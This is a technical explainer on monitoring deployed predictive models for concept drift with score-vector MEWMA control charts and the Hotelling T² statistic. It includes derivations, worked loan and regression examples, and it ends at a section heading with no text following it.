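# Detecting concept drift in deployed predictive models with Hotelling T² control charts

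## What is concept drift, and what does a control chart do?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A model learns this relationship from past cases, and a bank or hospital then applies it to new cases for months or years. If the relationship changes during that time, the model becomes outdated. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to detect changes in production processes. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) monitors a fitted model with a control chart that averages many quantities over time and combines the averages into a single number, the Hotelling T² statistic. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2025) uses the same chart but sets its alarm threshold differently.

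### Two ways for data to change

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. For a loan, X might hold the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and Y records whether the borrower defaults. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X)$$

P(X) describes the mix of applicants. The model approximates P(Y|X), the chance that an applicant with given inputs will default. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) unchanged.

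Suppose that 80% of a lender's applicants have little debt and default 2% of the time, while the other 20% have heavy debt and default 10% of the time. The overall default rate is 3.6%. It could rise to 6% because heavily indebted people start to apply more often and make up half of all applicants. This is covariate shift, and a model that predicts default rates of 2% and 10% for the two groups is still right about both. The overall rate could also rise to 6% if the mix of applicants stays the same but heavily indebted borrowers start to default 22% of the time, perhaps because interest rates have gone up. This is concept drift, and the model's 10% prediction is now far too low. The lender cannot tell the two cases apart from the overall default rate alone, but can do so with records that pair each outcome with its inputs, because they give the default rate within each group.

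This kind of drift often starts with a change in something the model doesn't take as input. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that uses patient data to predict whether the bacteria in a hospital infection will respond to an antibiotic. Equipment failures, staff changes and seasonal outbreaks can alter the resistance of new strains, and the model then keeps classifying resistant bacteria as sensitive. In credit scoring, drift can begin before the model is in use, because agencies usually fit their models to three to five years of past data.

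In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of research on model monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) call a change in the inputs "feature drift" and note that it may do no harm, whereas concept drift usually makes predictions worse. Concept drift is also harder to see. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running, so operators watch the inputs and predictions instead. Predictions depend only on the inputs, so if P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, the inputs and predictions will have the same distributions as before.

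The score-based chart therefore needs the true outcome of every case it uses. It also needs a fixed model. Wu and Apley compare a stream of individual (X,Y) pairs with one baseline model that they never refit to the new data. Adaptive learning, by contrast, keeps updating the model as cases arrive, and profile monitoring, an older industrial technique, fits a new model to each batch of data and compares the fits.

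### The control chart

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*). In its simplest form, it plots one measurement over time, such as the diameter of a piston ring, with a centre line at the mean of the stable process and a control limit on either side. While the process is stable, nearly all points fall between the limits. A point outside them is an alarm that prompts someone to look for a cause.

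Chance alone will occasionally push a point past a limit, causing a false alarm. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, uses limits that a stable process crosses once in a thousand points on each side, or twice in a thousand overall. For normally distributed data, these limits are close to the familiar three standard deviations. NIST calls the figure purely arbitrary. Wider limits mean fewer wasted searches for a cause but slower discovery of real changes, and the right balance depends on how harmful a wasted search is compared with a late discovery.

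An analyst uses a control chart in two phases. In Phase I, the analyst takes past data from a stable period, estimates how the process behaves and sets the control limit. In Phase II, the analyst applies that limit to new data as they arrive. If the process changed during the Phase I period, the estimates describe stable behavior poorly, which makes Phase II less reliable.

Statisticians judge a chart by its run length, the number of observations until it first signals. The expected value of this number, the average run length (ARL), should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. On a chart that tests each independent observation separately, a false-alarm probability of 0.002 per observation gives an ARL of 1/0.002 = 500, though about half of such runs end within the first 350 observations. Once a change has happened, the relevant measure is the detection delay, the number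 of observations between the change and the first alarm after it.

### Why average over time?

A process can change while every point stays inside the control limits. NIST gives an example in which the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line, a pattern that is clearly not random. Shewhart's rule misses such patterns because it tests each point separately.

S. W. Roberts proposed a remedy in 1959, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). It replaces each observation $x_t$ with a running average:

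$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation. With λ = 0.25, the weights going back in time are 0.25, 0.19, 0.14, 0.11 and so on, which gives the chart a memory of roughly 1/λ = 4 observations. With λ = 1, the chart uses only the newest observation and is the same as a Shewhart chart.

Averaging helps because it shrinks noise much more than it shrinks a lasting shift. If the observations are independent with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows step by step that this sum approaches λ/(2 − λ). For λ = 0.25 that limit is 1/7, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.38σ. But a lasting shift in the mean affects every new observation, and after six of them the average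 is expected to have moved 82% of the way to the new mean.

Lucas and Saccucci illustrate this with a simulated process that has a stable mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After observation 10, the mean rises by about one standard deviation and stays there. The table starts at observation 7.

| Observation | Process | Single value | EWMA (λ = 0.25) | EWMA outside ±1.134? |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
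| 7 | stable | 1.5 | −0.032 | no |
| 8 | stable | −0.6 | −0.174 | no |
| 9 | stable | 1.0 | 0.119 | no |
| 10 | stable | −0.9 | −0.135 | no |
| 11 | shifted | 1.2 | 0.198 | no |
| 12 | shifted | 0.5 | 0.274 | no |
| 13 | shifted | 2.6 | 0.855 | no |
| 14 | shifted | 0.7 | 0.817 | no |
| 15 | shifted | 1.1 | 0.887 | no |
| 16 | shifted | 2.0 | 1.166 | yes |
| 17 | shifted | 1.4 | 1.224 | yes |
| 18 | shifted | 1.9 | 1.393 | yes |
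| 19 | shifted | 0.8 | 1.245 | yes |

The shift is hard to see in the individual values. Six of the nine shifted values are smaller than the 1.5 observed at observation 7, before the change. A Shewhart chart with limits at ±3.09 never signals in this series. The EWMA chart, with limits three standard deviations of the EWMA statistic from zero, signals at observation 16, the sixth after the change.

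The comparison is fair, since both charts have an ARL of 500 while the process is stable. However, this series somewhat favors the EWMA. Over many repetitions of a one-standard-deviation shift, Lucas and Saccucci put its average delay at 10.9 observations, against 54.6 for the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is faster for large shifts. It detects a shift of four standard deviations after 1.22 observations on average, against 1.73 for this EWMA, because the weighted average takes longer to reflect the change.

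### Distance when several quantities vary together

A predictive model usually has many parameters, and the chart has to follow a whole vector of numbers instead of one diameter. A separate chart for each component would ignore the way the components move together. Covariance measures this for two quantities U and V with means $\mu_U$ and $\mu_V$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = E\left[(U-\mu_U)(V-\mu_V)\right]$$

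It is positive if U tends to be high when V is high, and negative if U tends to be high when V is low. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each component on its diagonal and the covariances of all pairs elsewhere. With it one can define a squared distance between a point x and the mean μ that takes account of the normal pattern of variation:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

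For a single quantity, the scaled squared distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With two quantities, it also depends on their correlation. If each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the origin in ordinary distance, and neither has a component beyond three standard deviations. But the two quantities usually rise and fall together, so the second point is much more unusual. Its scaled squared distance is 40, compared with 4.4 for the first. If the data are normally distributed, a value above 4.4 occurs by chance about one time in nine, and a value above 40 about twice in a billion.

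In *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*, Harold Hotelling traces the use of this distance in quality control to wartime tests of bombsights, which he described in print in 1947. Each test bomb had two errors, one along the line of flight and one across it. The errors across were distinctly larger because a crew could not easily correct the aircraft's course in the last few seconds. To separate normal bombs from defective ones, Hotelling preferred an ellipse on which the scaled distance is constant to a circle around the target. If the ellipse and circle each contain 99% of normal bombs, the ellipse has the smaller area because it covers the places where normal bombs fall most densely. Abnormal bombs that scatter widely are then less likely to land inside it and pass as normal. Hotelling noted that this argument covers a very wide class of abnormalities, but not every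 kind.

In practice nobody knows Σ exactly. Hotelling estimated it from the record of an initial period and then measured later bombs against it, two steps that correspond to what are now called Phase I and Phase II. The statistic with an estimated matrix is T². Hotelling credits P. C. Mahalanobis with the idea of using a multiple of T as a distance, and mentions that David Durand had already used T² to tell good loan applications from bad ones.

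### Fitting a model by maximum likelihood

What remains is to get from a predictive model to a vector that a chart can follow, and this goes through the likelihood. Let θ stand for the model's parameters. The log-likelihood of one case is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \log P(y|x;\theta)$$

If a model gives an applicant a 5% chance of default and the applicant repays, the log-likelihood is log 0.95, or about −0.05. If the applicant defaults, it is log 0.05, or about −3.0. (For a continuous outcome, a probability density takes the place of the probability.) Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values under which the training cases, taken together, were most probable:

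$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i|x_i;\theta)$$

The simplest example is a model with no inputs and one parameter, the default probability p. With 5 defaults among 100 loans, the total log-likelihood is 5 log p + 95 log(1 − p). Its slope, 5/p − 95/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.05, the observed default rate. Larger models work the same way, with one slope for each parameter.

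Because the chart uses these slopes, it directly suits only models with a fixed set of parameters in which the likelihood can be differentiated. Wu and Apley list neural networks and generalized linear models, a family that includes the logistic regressions common in credit scoring. The chart can't be applied directly to random forests or boosted trees such as XGBoost, because they have no such set of parameters.

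### The procedure in five steps

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood to past cases. Zhang and colleagues first check these cases for drift and drop the portion in which they find it. From here on the parameters stay fixed.
2. For each new case, once its outcome is known, compute the score vector: the gradient of that case's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, at their fitted values. Over the training cases these vectors average zero, and concept drift generally moves their mean away from it.
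3. Smooth the score vectors over time with a multivariate EWMA (MEWMA), which applies Roberts's formula to vectors. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, introduced this version.
4. Compute T², the squared distance of the smoothed vector from its reference mean, scaled by the covariance matrix of the score vectors.
5. Compare T² with the control limit from Phase I, and raise an alarm if it is higher. An upper limit is enough, because T² grows whichever way the smoothed vector moves from the reference mean.

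## Why does the average score vector move when the input-output relationship changes?

A case's score vector is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. At the fitted parameters, the score vectors of the training cases average to zero. If the relationship between inputs and outcome later changes, other parameter values usually fit the new cases better, so the score vectors of those cases, computed at the old values, no longer average to zero.

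### The score of a single case

For a case with inputs x and outcome y, the score vector is

$$s(\theta; x, y) = \nabla_\theta \log P(y|x;\theta)$$

The score vector has one component for each parameter. A positive component means that a slightly higher value of that parameter would have made the observed outcome more probable.

The one-parameter loan model from earlier has a fitted default probability of p = 0.05. A default has a score of 1/p = 20, and a repayment has a score of −1/(1 − p) = −1.05. As long as 5% of borrowers default, the mean score is 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1.05 = 0. If the default rate rises to 8% and p stays at 0.05, the mean score becomes 0.08 × 20 − 0.92 × 1.05 = 0.63, which is positive because p is now too low.

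These gradients take little computation. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, moves the parameters a small step along the score of each case or small batch of cases. As Zhang and colleagues point out, software that trains a model this way already calculates nearly everything the chart needs.

### Why the mean is zero at the true parameters

Suppose that the model has the right form and that $\theta_0$ is the true parameter vector. Fix the inputs at some value x and average the score over the outcomes that could follow:

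$$
\begin{aligned}
E\left[s(\theta_0; x, Y)\,|\,x\right] &= \int \nabla_\theta \log P(y|x;\theta_0)\; P(y|x;\theta_0)\,dy \\
&= \int \frac{\nabla_\theta P(y|x;\theta_0)}{P(y|x;\theta_0)}\; P(y|x;\theta_0)\,dy \\
&= \int \nabla_\theta P(y|x;\theta_0)\,dy \\
&= \nabla_\theta \int P(y|x;\theta_0)\,dy \\
&= \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of a mean. The second uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the two probabilities cancel in the third. The fourth swaps the derivative and the integral, which is allowed for smooth models whose range of possible outcomes does not depend on θ. The last line holds because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. For a yes-or-no outcome, a sum replaces the integral.

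The proof holds for each x separately, so the mean score is zero for any distribution of inputs. If the model is correct, covariate shift therefore leaves the mean score at zero, although it can change the spread of the scores.

The lender with two groups of applicants shows the difference. Suppose it uses a logistic regression with an intercept and one input, which is 1 for heavily indebted applicants and 0 for the rest. The model predicts default rates of 2% and 10%. In logistic regression the score vector is the prediction error times the inputs, (Y − p)X, where X begins with a 1 for the intercept. Only four kinds of case can occur:

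| Case | Score, intercept | Score, debt | Share at first | Share after covariate shift | Share after concept drift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Little debt, default | 0.98 | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Little debt, repaid | −0.02 | 0 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 78.4% |
| Heavy debt, default | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Heavy debt, repaid | −0.10 | −0.10 | 18.0% | 45.0% | 15.6% |
| **Mean score** | | | **(0, 0)** | **(0, 0)** | **(0.024, 0.024)** |

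Both changes raise the overall default rate equally, but only concept drift moves the mean score.

### Why the training scores average zero even if the model is wrong

In practice nobody knows the true parameters, and the chart uses the fitted values $\hat\theta$. The average score over the n training cases is the slope of their average log-likelihood, and at the maximum this slope is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\hat\theta; x_i, y_i) = \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i|x_i;\theta)\,\Big|_{\theta=\hat\theta} = 0$$

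This needs no assumption about the model's form. A straight line fitted to a curve also has training scores that average zero.

The mean score of new cases differs slightly from zero even if nothing has changed, because $\hat\theta$ is the best fit to the training sample and not to the whole population. Wu and Apley show that for a correct model this mean is about $-I(\theta_0)(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information. Across possible training samples, this offset averages zero and has covariance $I(\theta_0)/n$. With 10,000 training cases, its standard deviation is one hundredth of a single score's.

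Many models are also trained with a penalty on large parameter values. The scores computed without the penalty term then average to a constant instead of zero, but the chart removes this constant when it subtracts the reference mean.

### How far does the mean move?

Linear regression gives the simplest answer. Let $Y = X^{T}\theta + \varepsilon$, where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The score vector is the residual times the inputs, divided by the noise variance:

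$$s(\theta; X, Y) = \frac{(Y - X^{T}\theta)\,X}{\sigma^2}$$

Now let the true parameters change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, while the model keeps $\theta_0$. The residual becomes $\varepsilon + X^{T}\Delta\theta$. The noise still averages zero, which leaves

$$E_{\theta_1}\left[s(\theta_0; X, Y)\right] = \frac{E[XX^{T}]}{\sigma^2}\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix in front of Δθ is the Fisher information of linear regression, and the formula is exact for a change of any size. Suppose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and σ = 1. If the first coefficient rises by 0.2 and the second stays the same, the mean score moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1). The second component moves only because the inputs are correlated, and Fisher decoupling later removes this effect.

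Generalized linear models cover logistic and Poisson regression as well. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the probability of an outcome is

$$P(Y|X;\theta) = \exp\left\{\frac{Y\psi - b(\psi)}{a} + c(Y)\right\}, \qquad \psi = X^{T}\theta$$

Here a is a constant that sets the spread, and the functions b and c depend on the kind of outcome. The mean of Y given X is b′(ψ), the first derivative of b, and its variance is a·b″(ψ). For logistic regression, ψ is the log-odds of default, a is 1, b′(ψ) is the default probability p and b″(ψ) is p(1 − p). Differentiating the log-likelihood again gives an error times the inputs, $(Y - b'(\psi))X/a$. After the change, the mean of Y is $b'(X^{T}\theta_1)$, so

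$$E_{\theta_1}\left[s(\theta_0; X, Y)\right] = \frac{1}{a}E\left[\left(b'(X^{T}\theta_1) - b'(X^{T}\theta_0)\right)X\right] \approx \frac{1}{a}E\left[b''(X^{T}\theta_0)\,XX^{T}\right]\Delta\theta$$

The approximation replaces the curve b′ with its tangent, so it works best for small changes. In the lender's case, the rise in defaults from 10% to 22% raises the debt coefficient by 0.93. The formula predicts a mean score of 0.017 in both components, while the exact value is 0.024. The predicted direction is right, but the change is far too large for the formula to be accurate.

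Any smooth model follows the same pattern. For a small Δθ, the new probability of an outcome is about $P(y|x;\theta_0)\left(1 + s^{T}\Delta\theta\right)$, because the score is the relative rate at which that probability changes. Averaging the score under the new probabilities gives

$$E_{\theta_1}[s] \approx E_{\theta_0}[s] + E_{\theta_0}[ss^{T}]\,\Delta\theta = I(\theta_0)\,\Delta\theta$$

The first term is zero by the proof above. The second term contains the covariance matrix of the scores, which is the Fisher information. A given change in a parameter therefore moves the mean score further when the data are more informative about that parameter.

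### When does "if and only if" hold?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under fairly general conditions, the mean score changes if and only if P(Y|X;θ) changes. The "only if" direction follows from the zero-mean property and needs no further restriction when the model is correct. The "if" direction relies on the approximation $I(\theta_0)\Delta\theta$, so it requires a small change and a Fisher information matrix that does not map a nonzero Δθ to zero.

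The second condition, identifiability, requires different parameter values to give different predictions. If two inputs of a regression are always equal, only the sum of their coefficients matters. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the mean score at zero, but it also leaves the predictions unchanged, so there is no drift for the chart to detect.

The size of the change matters because the mean score is a slope, and a slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Suppose a regression with one parameter predicts cos θ for half of all cases and sin θ for the other half, and the fitted value is θ = 0. If the true value jumps to π, the correct prediction for the first half goes from 1 to −1. The mean score stays at zero, though, because θ = 0 has gone from the best possible value to the worst.

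This can't happen in ordinary linear, logistic or Poisson regression. Multiplying the exact mean score by Δθ gives

$$\Delta\theta^{T} E_{\theta_1}[s] = \frac{1}{a}E\left[\left(b'(\psi_1) - b'(\psi_0)\right)(\psi_1 - \psi_0)\right]$$

where $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ are the old and new values of $X^{T}\theta$. Since b′ always increases, the two differences have the same sign, and their product is positive wherever ψ has changed. The mean score is then nonzero for a change of any size, provided that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their log-likelihood can have many peaks and valleys.

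### What replaces the true parameters in a wrong model?

Most models only approximate P(Y|X), so they have no true parameters. The pseudo-true parameter takes their place. It is the value θ* that maximizes the expected log-likelihood under the real distribution P of inputs and outcomes:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_\theta M_P(\theta), \qquad M_P(\theta) = E_P\left[\log p_\theta(Y|X)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's version of P(Y|X). As the training sample grows, the maximum-likelihood fit approaches θ*. Wu and Apley credit this theory to a 1982 paper by the econometrician Halbert White and use it to prove their Theorem C.1. Let $P_0$ be the distribution before a change and $P_1$ the one after it, with pseudo-true parameters θ* and $\theta_1^{*}$. The theorem has three parts:

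1. Before the change, the mean score at θ* is zero.
2. If $\theta_1^{*}$ differs from θ*, the mean score at θ* after the change is some nonzero vector $\mu_1$.
3. The expected value of the MEWMA then approaches $\mu_1$. After i new observations it has covered a fraction $1 - (1-\lambda)^i$ of the way.

The first part holds because the mean score is the slope of the expected log-likelihood, which is zero at the maximum. For the second part, suppose the mean score at θ* were still zero after the change. Then θ* would be a flat point of the new expected log-likelihood. Wu and Apley assume that the only flat point is the maximum, so θ* would equal $\theta_1^{*}$, which contradicts the premise. The third part follows from the averaging formula. With λ = 0.01, for example, the expected MEWMA has moved 63% of the way to the new mean score after 100 observations.

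The assumption of a single flat point excludes the valley in the cosine example. It is reasonable for logistic regression but, strictly speaking, fails for standard neural networks. Swapping two hidden nodes along with their weights leaves every prediction the same, so the best parameter vector is never unique. For neural networks, the theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a signal but doesn't guarantee one.

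If the model has the wrong form, the mean score can also move for reasons other than concept drift. Suppose Y is x² plus noise, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1. If the true curve steepens to 1.5x², the best slope rises to 1.5 and the mean score moves. But if the curve stays the same and the inputs shift to between 1 and 2, the best slope becomes 3, and the mean score moves without any concept drift. Conversely, the mean score stays at zero if the curve changes but the best-fitting line does not.

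### Evidence from imperfect models

The theorem does not specify how large the nonzero mean will be, so the method needs testing with models that are clearly wrong. Wu and Apley tested it on a simulated nonlinear oscillator, a vibrating mechanical system that their small neural network could only roughly approximate. They changed the system's physical parameters after 200 observations in each of 8,000 simulated runs. At both noise levels they tried, the share of runs above the control limit was close to the intended 0.1% before the change and rose quickly towards 100% after it. Wu and Apley also cite earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues as support for using the chart with imperfect models.

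Materials science offers a more direct comparison. In *Nonstationarity Analysis of Materials Microstructures via Fisher Score Vectors*, Zhang, Apley and Chen (2020) looked for changes in microscope images. They trained a model to predict each pixel's brightness from the surrounding pixels in a square 11 pixels wide. The model describes the material's texture. A different texture has a different relationship between neighbouring pixels, so it should move the mean score. They averaged the scores over space instead of time and calculated T² at each pixel.

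One set of images showed silica particles in a plastic. The reference images and the later ones differed in how densely the particles were packed. A linear regression predicted the pixels much less accurately than a neural network with ten hidden nodes, but it detected the change about equally well.

The second test used simulated textures, so the true model was known. For one pair of textures, the simulation passed a linear process through an exponential function with a floor and a ceiling, so a linear model had the wrong form. The linear model still detected changes almost as well as the neural network. With the neural network, the score-based charts detected differences between textures that were hard to see by eye. A chart of the same network's average residuals had a detection rate barely above its false-alarm rate.

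The residual chart probably failed because Zhang, Apley and Chen rescaled every image to have mean 0 and variance 1, which holds the average brightness fixed. In a linear model, the average residual is only the intercept component of the score, so it stays near zero even if the relationships between neighbouring pixels change. The other components multiply each residual by a neighbour's brightness and can detect the change.

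A separate chart monitored the residual standard deviation σ, whose score depends on the squared residual. This chart was more powerful than the chart for the prediction parameters in some simulations and less powerful in others. The drifts the method can detect therefore depend on which parameters the score includes.

These tests support the claim that a wrong model's mean score can reveal a change, but the evidence is limited. The paper describes the linear model's performance in words, without giving figures. The tests also used images, where thousands of pixels show the same texture, whereas a lender's data arrive one case at a time. They don't show how many loans it would take to detect a change.

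A further experiment in the study fitted one model to a whole image of steel that contained two kinds of crystal structure. The scores averaged about zero over the image, but not within each kind of structure. Grouping pixels with similar local averages mapped the two structures closely, apart from some smoothed edges and small missing islands. Training data collected over time can hide drift in the same way, because scores that average above zero in the early years and below zero in the later ones can cancel out overall.

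### Older tests for a change in parameters

Economists had already used this fact to test whether a regression stayed the same over a historical period. Zhang and colleagues trace this use of score vectors to Chung-Ming Kuan and Kurt Hornik in 1995, Achim Zeileis in 2005, and Zeileis and Hornik in 2007. If one model fits the whole period, running totals of its scores wander randomly and end at zero. If the parameters changed partway through, the totals tend to drift steadily away from zero until the change and then return.

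Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, brought a test of this kind to models trained by gradient methods. They assume that the model is correct and ask whether its parameters jumped once, at an unknown time τ. After fitting the model to all n observations, they add up the scores after each possible τ and measure how far the sum is from zero:

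$$R(\tau) = S_{\tau+1:n}^{T}\; I_\tau^{-1}\; S_{\tau+1:n}$$

S is the sum of the scores after τ, and $I_\tau$ estimates its covariance matrix, so R is a scaled squared distance like T². If nothing changed, R(τ) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. The test takes the largest R over all τ and uses a higher threshold to account for the many values of τ tested. A second version scans small groups of parameters, because noise in the other parameters can hide a jump in one out of a hundred.

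Liu and colleagues tried both versions on the subtitles of four television series, two polite and two rude. They joined the subtitles of two seasons at a time and tested for a change between them. Both versions detected all 32 changes between polite and rude. Among the 32 pairs with no such change, the full test raised an alarm in 27 and the scan in 11. Two polite series can differ in topic, and the test reacts to any change in the parameters, including changes its user doesn't care about.

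Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea for continuous monitoring. The older tests are applied to a finished series, usually to find a single break. Their chart follows a recent average of new cases, so the parameters need not have jumped just once. They can drift slowly, change several times or return to their old values. Zhang and colleagues also added separate charts that help show which parameters moved and in which direction. They gave up the formal hypothesis test and describe their method as more exploratory.

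## How is the T² statistic computed?

Each time the outcome of a new case becomes known, the monitoring software computes the case's score vector, adds it to a running average and measures how far this average is from its reference mean. Write $s_t$ for the score vector of the t-th new case. The running average is the MEWMA:

$$z_t = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

T² is its squared distance from the reference mean:

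$$T_t^2 = (z_t - \bar{s})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z_t - \bar{s})$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of individual score vectors in stable data. Wu and Apley start the average at $z_0 = 0$, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggest starting it at the mean score of a small initial batch. With λ = 0.01, the starting value has 37% of the weight after 100 cases and 2% after 400.

### A worked example

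Wu and Apley illustrate the method with a simulated regression that is simple enough to follow by hand:

$$y = 5 + 16x + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 16, and x is spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. They fit a straight line to 2,000 training cases and set λ = 0.01. The first 200 new cases follow the same equation as the training cases. Concept drift then begins, and each later case has a 50% chance of following y = 3 + 12x + ε instead.

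The model has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so the score vector has two components:

$$s = (y - \hat{y})\,(1,\ x)$$

The formula for linear regression in the previous section divided by the noise variance. Wu and Apley skip this division, which makes every score 16 times larger and every entry of Σ 256 times larger, so T² stays the same. They also fit the line with a small penalty on large parameter values. The calculation below omits this penalty, which shifts each score by less than 0.001.

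While nothing has changed, the residual is the noise ε, so the score is (ε, εx). Both components have variance 16, because x has variance 1, and their covariance is zero, because x has mean 0. T² is therefore the sum of the squared components of $z_t - \bar{s}$, divided by 16. Suppose the fitted line equals the true one, $\bar{s}$ is zero, and the running average is currently (0.20, −0.10). The next case has x = 1.5 and y = 35.

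| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Prediction | 5 + 16 × 1.5 | 29 |
| Residual | 35 − 29 | 6 |
| Score vector | 6 × (1, 1.5) | (6, 9) |
| New average | 0.01 × (6, 9) + 0.99 × (0.20, −0.10) | (0.258, −0.009) |
| T² | (0.258² + 0.009²) / 16 | 0.0042 |

This case raised T² by about a third, from 0.0031. The squared distance of the new score alone is (6² + 9²)/16 = 7.3, more than a thousand times T².

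### Why is T² so small?

T² compares an average with the spread of single scores, and averages vary much less. To see how much less, start from $z_0 = 0$ and write the average out in full:

$$z_t = \lambda\left[s_t + (1-\lambda)s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)^2 s_{t-2} + \dots + (1-\lambda)^{t-1}s_1\right]$$

For a given fitted model, the scores of new stable cases are independent and share a covariance matrix, which is approximately Σ. The covariance of a weighted sum of independent vectors is the sum of their covariances multiplied by the squared weights:

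$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Cov}(z_t) &= \lambda^2\left[1 + (1-\lambda)^2 + \dots + (1-\lambda)^{2(t-1)}\right]\Sigma \\
&= \lambda^2\,\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}}{1-(1-\lambda)^2}\,\Sigma \\
&= \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]\Sigma
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line sums the geometric series, and the third uses $1-(1-\lambda)^2 = \lambda(2-\lambda)$. As t grows, the term in square brackets approaches 1, which leaves λ/(2 − λ), the same steady-state factor as for a single EWMA. For λ = 0.01 this factor is 0.0050, or 1/199, so the MEWMA varies as little as a plain average of 199 scores. The term in brackets is 0.87 after 100 cases and 0.98 after 200.

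The small offset that estimation error gives the mean score of new cases adds some variation of its own, with a covariance of about Σ/n across possible training samples. The MEWMA gradually takes on this offset. Wu and Apley combine the two sources:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_t) \approx \left\{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right] + \frac{1}{n}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{t}\right]^2\right\}\Sigma$$

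With λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, the factor in braces settles at 0.0050 + 0.0005 = 0.0055. Since $z_t$ averages many scores, it is close to normally distributed. If T² divided by the covariance of $z_t$ itself, as in the original chart of Lowry and colleagues, it would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. Dividing by Σ instead makes it smaller by a constant factor:

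$$T_t^2 \approx 0.0055\,\chi^2_2$$

A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom averages 2 and exceeds 13.8 one time in a thousand. T² therefore averages 0.011 and exceeds 0.076 one time in a thousand. The small scale doesn't matter because the control limit is on the same scale. After the drift in the example, the residual averages −(1 + 2x), and the mean score becomes (−1, −2). T² then rises towards (1² + 2²)/16 = 0.31, nearly thirty times its stable average.

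The factor of 0.0055 describes an average over many possible training samples. An operator has only one fitted model, and its offset stays the same while the model is in use. If the training sample happened to be unusual, T² will run somewhat high the whole time. The normal approximation also gets worse when one outcome is rare. At a default rate of 5%, a plain average of 199 loans includes only about ten defaults, and one or two more can change it noticeably.

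### Which data supply the mean and the covariance?

Zhang and colleagues split the stable data by time into an earlier training set and a later Phase I set. They fit the model to the training set and use the Phase I set to find the control limit. They estimate Σ from the training set only and $\bar{s}$ from the Phase I set only.

The covariance matrix Σ is estimated without Phase I data because the control limit is a high quantile of the T² values in the Phase I set. A matrix estimated from the same cases would fit their chance variation too closely. T² would then be smaller for these cases than for new ones, so the limit would be too low and the chart would raise too many false alarms.

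Zhang and colleagues keep training data out of $\bar{s}$ in case the relationship changed between the training and Phase I periods. Suppose the intercept in the running example had risen from 5 to 6 before Phase I began. The Phase I scores would then average (1, 0). If T² were measured from the training mean of (0, 0), the Phase I values would be high enough to roughly triple the limit, and the chart would be slow to detect later drift. Measuring from the Phase I mean avoids this, but the chart then treats an intercept of 6 as normal even though the model still predicts with 5. They rely on their separate check of the historical data to find such a change.

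Subtracting the Phase I mean $\bar{s}$ also removes the offset from the training sample. But $\bar{s}$ has its own sampling error, so 1/m replaces 1/n in the covariance formula, where m is the number of cases in the Phase I set.

Wu and Apley estimate both quantities from all n training cases instead of splitting the data, which makes $\bar{s}$ zero by construction. However, a flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so its residuals are smaller on those data than on new cases. This makes Σ too small and T² too large. With two parameters and 2,000 cases the difference is about 0.2%, but for a large neural network it can be substantial. Wu and Apley caution against treating Σ as an estimate of the covariance of new scores, and they set their control limit to allow for the difference.

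### What if the covariance matrix has no usable inverse?

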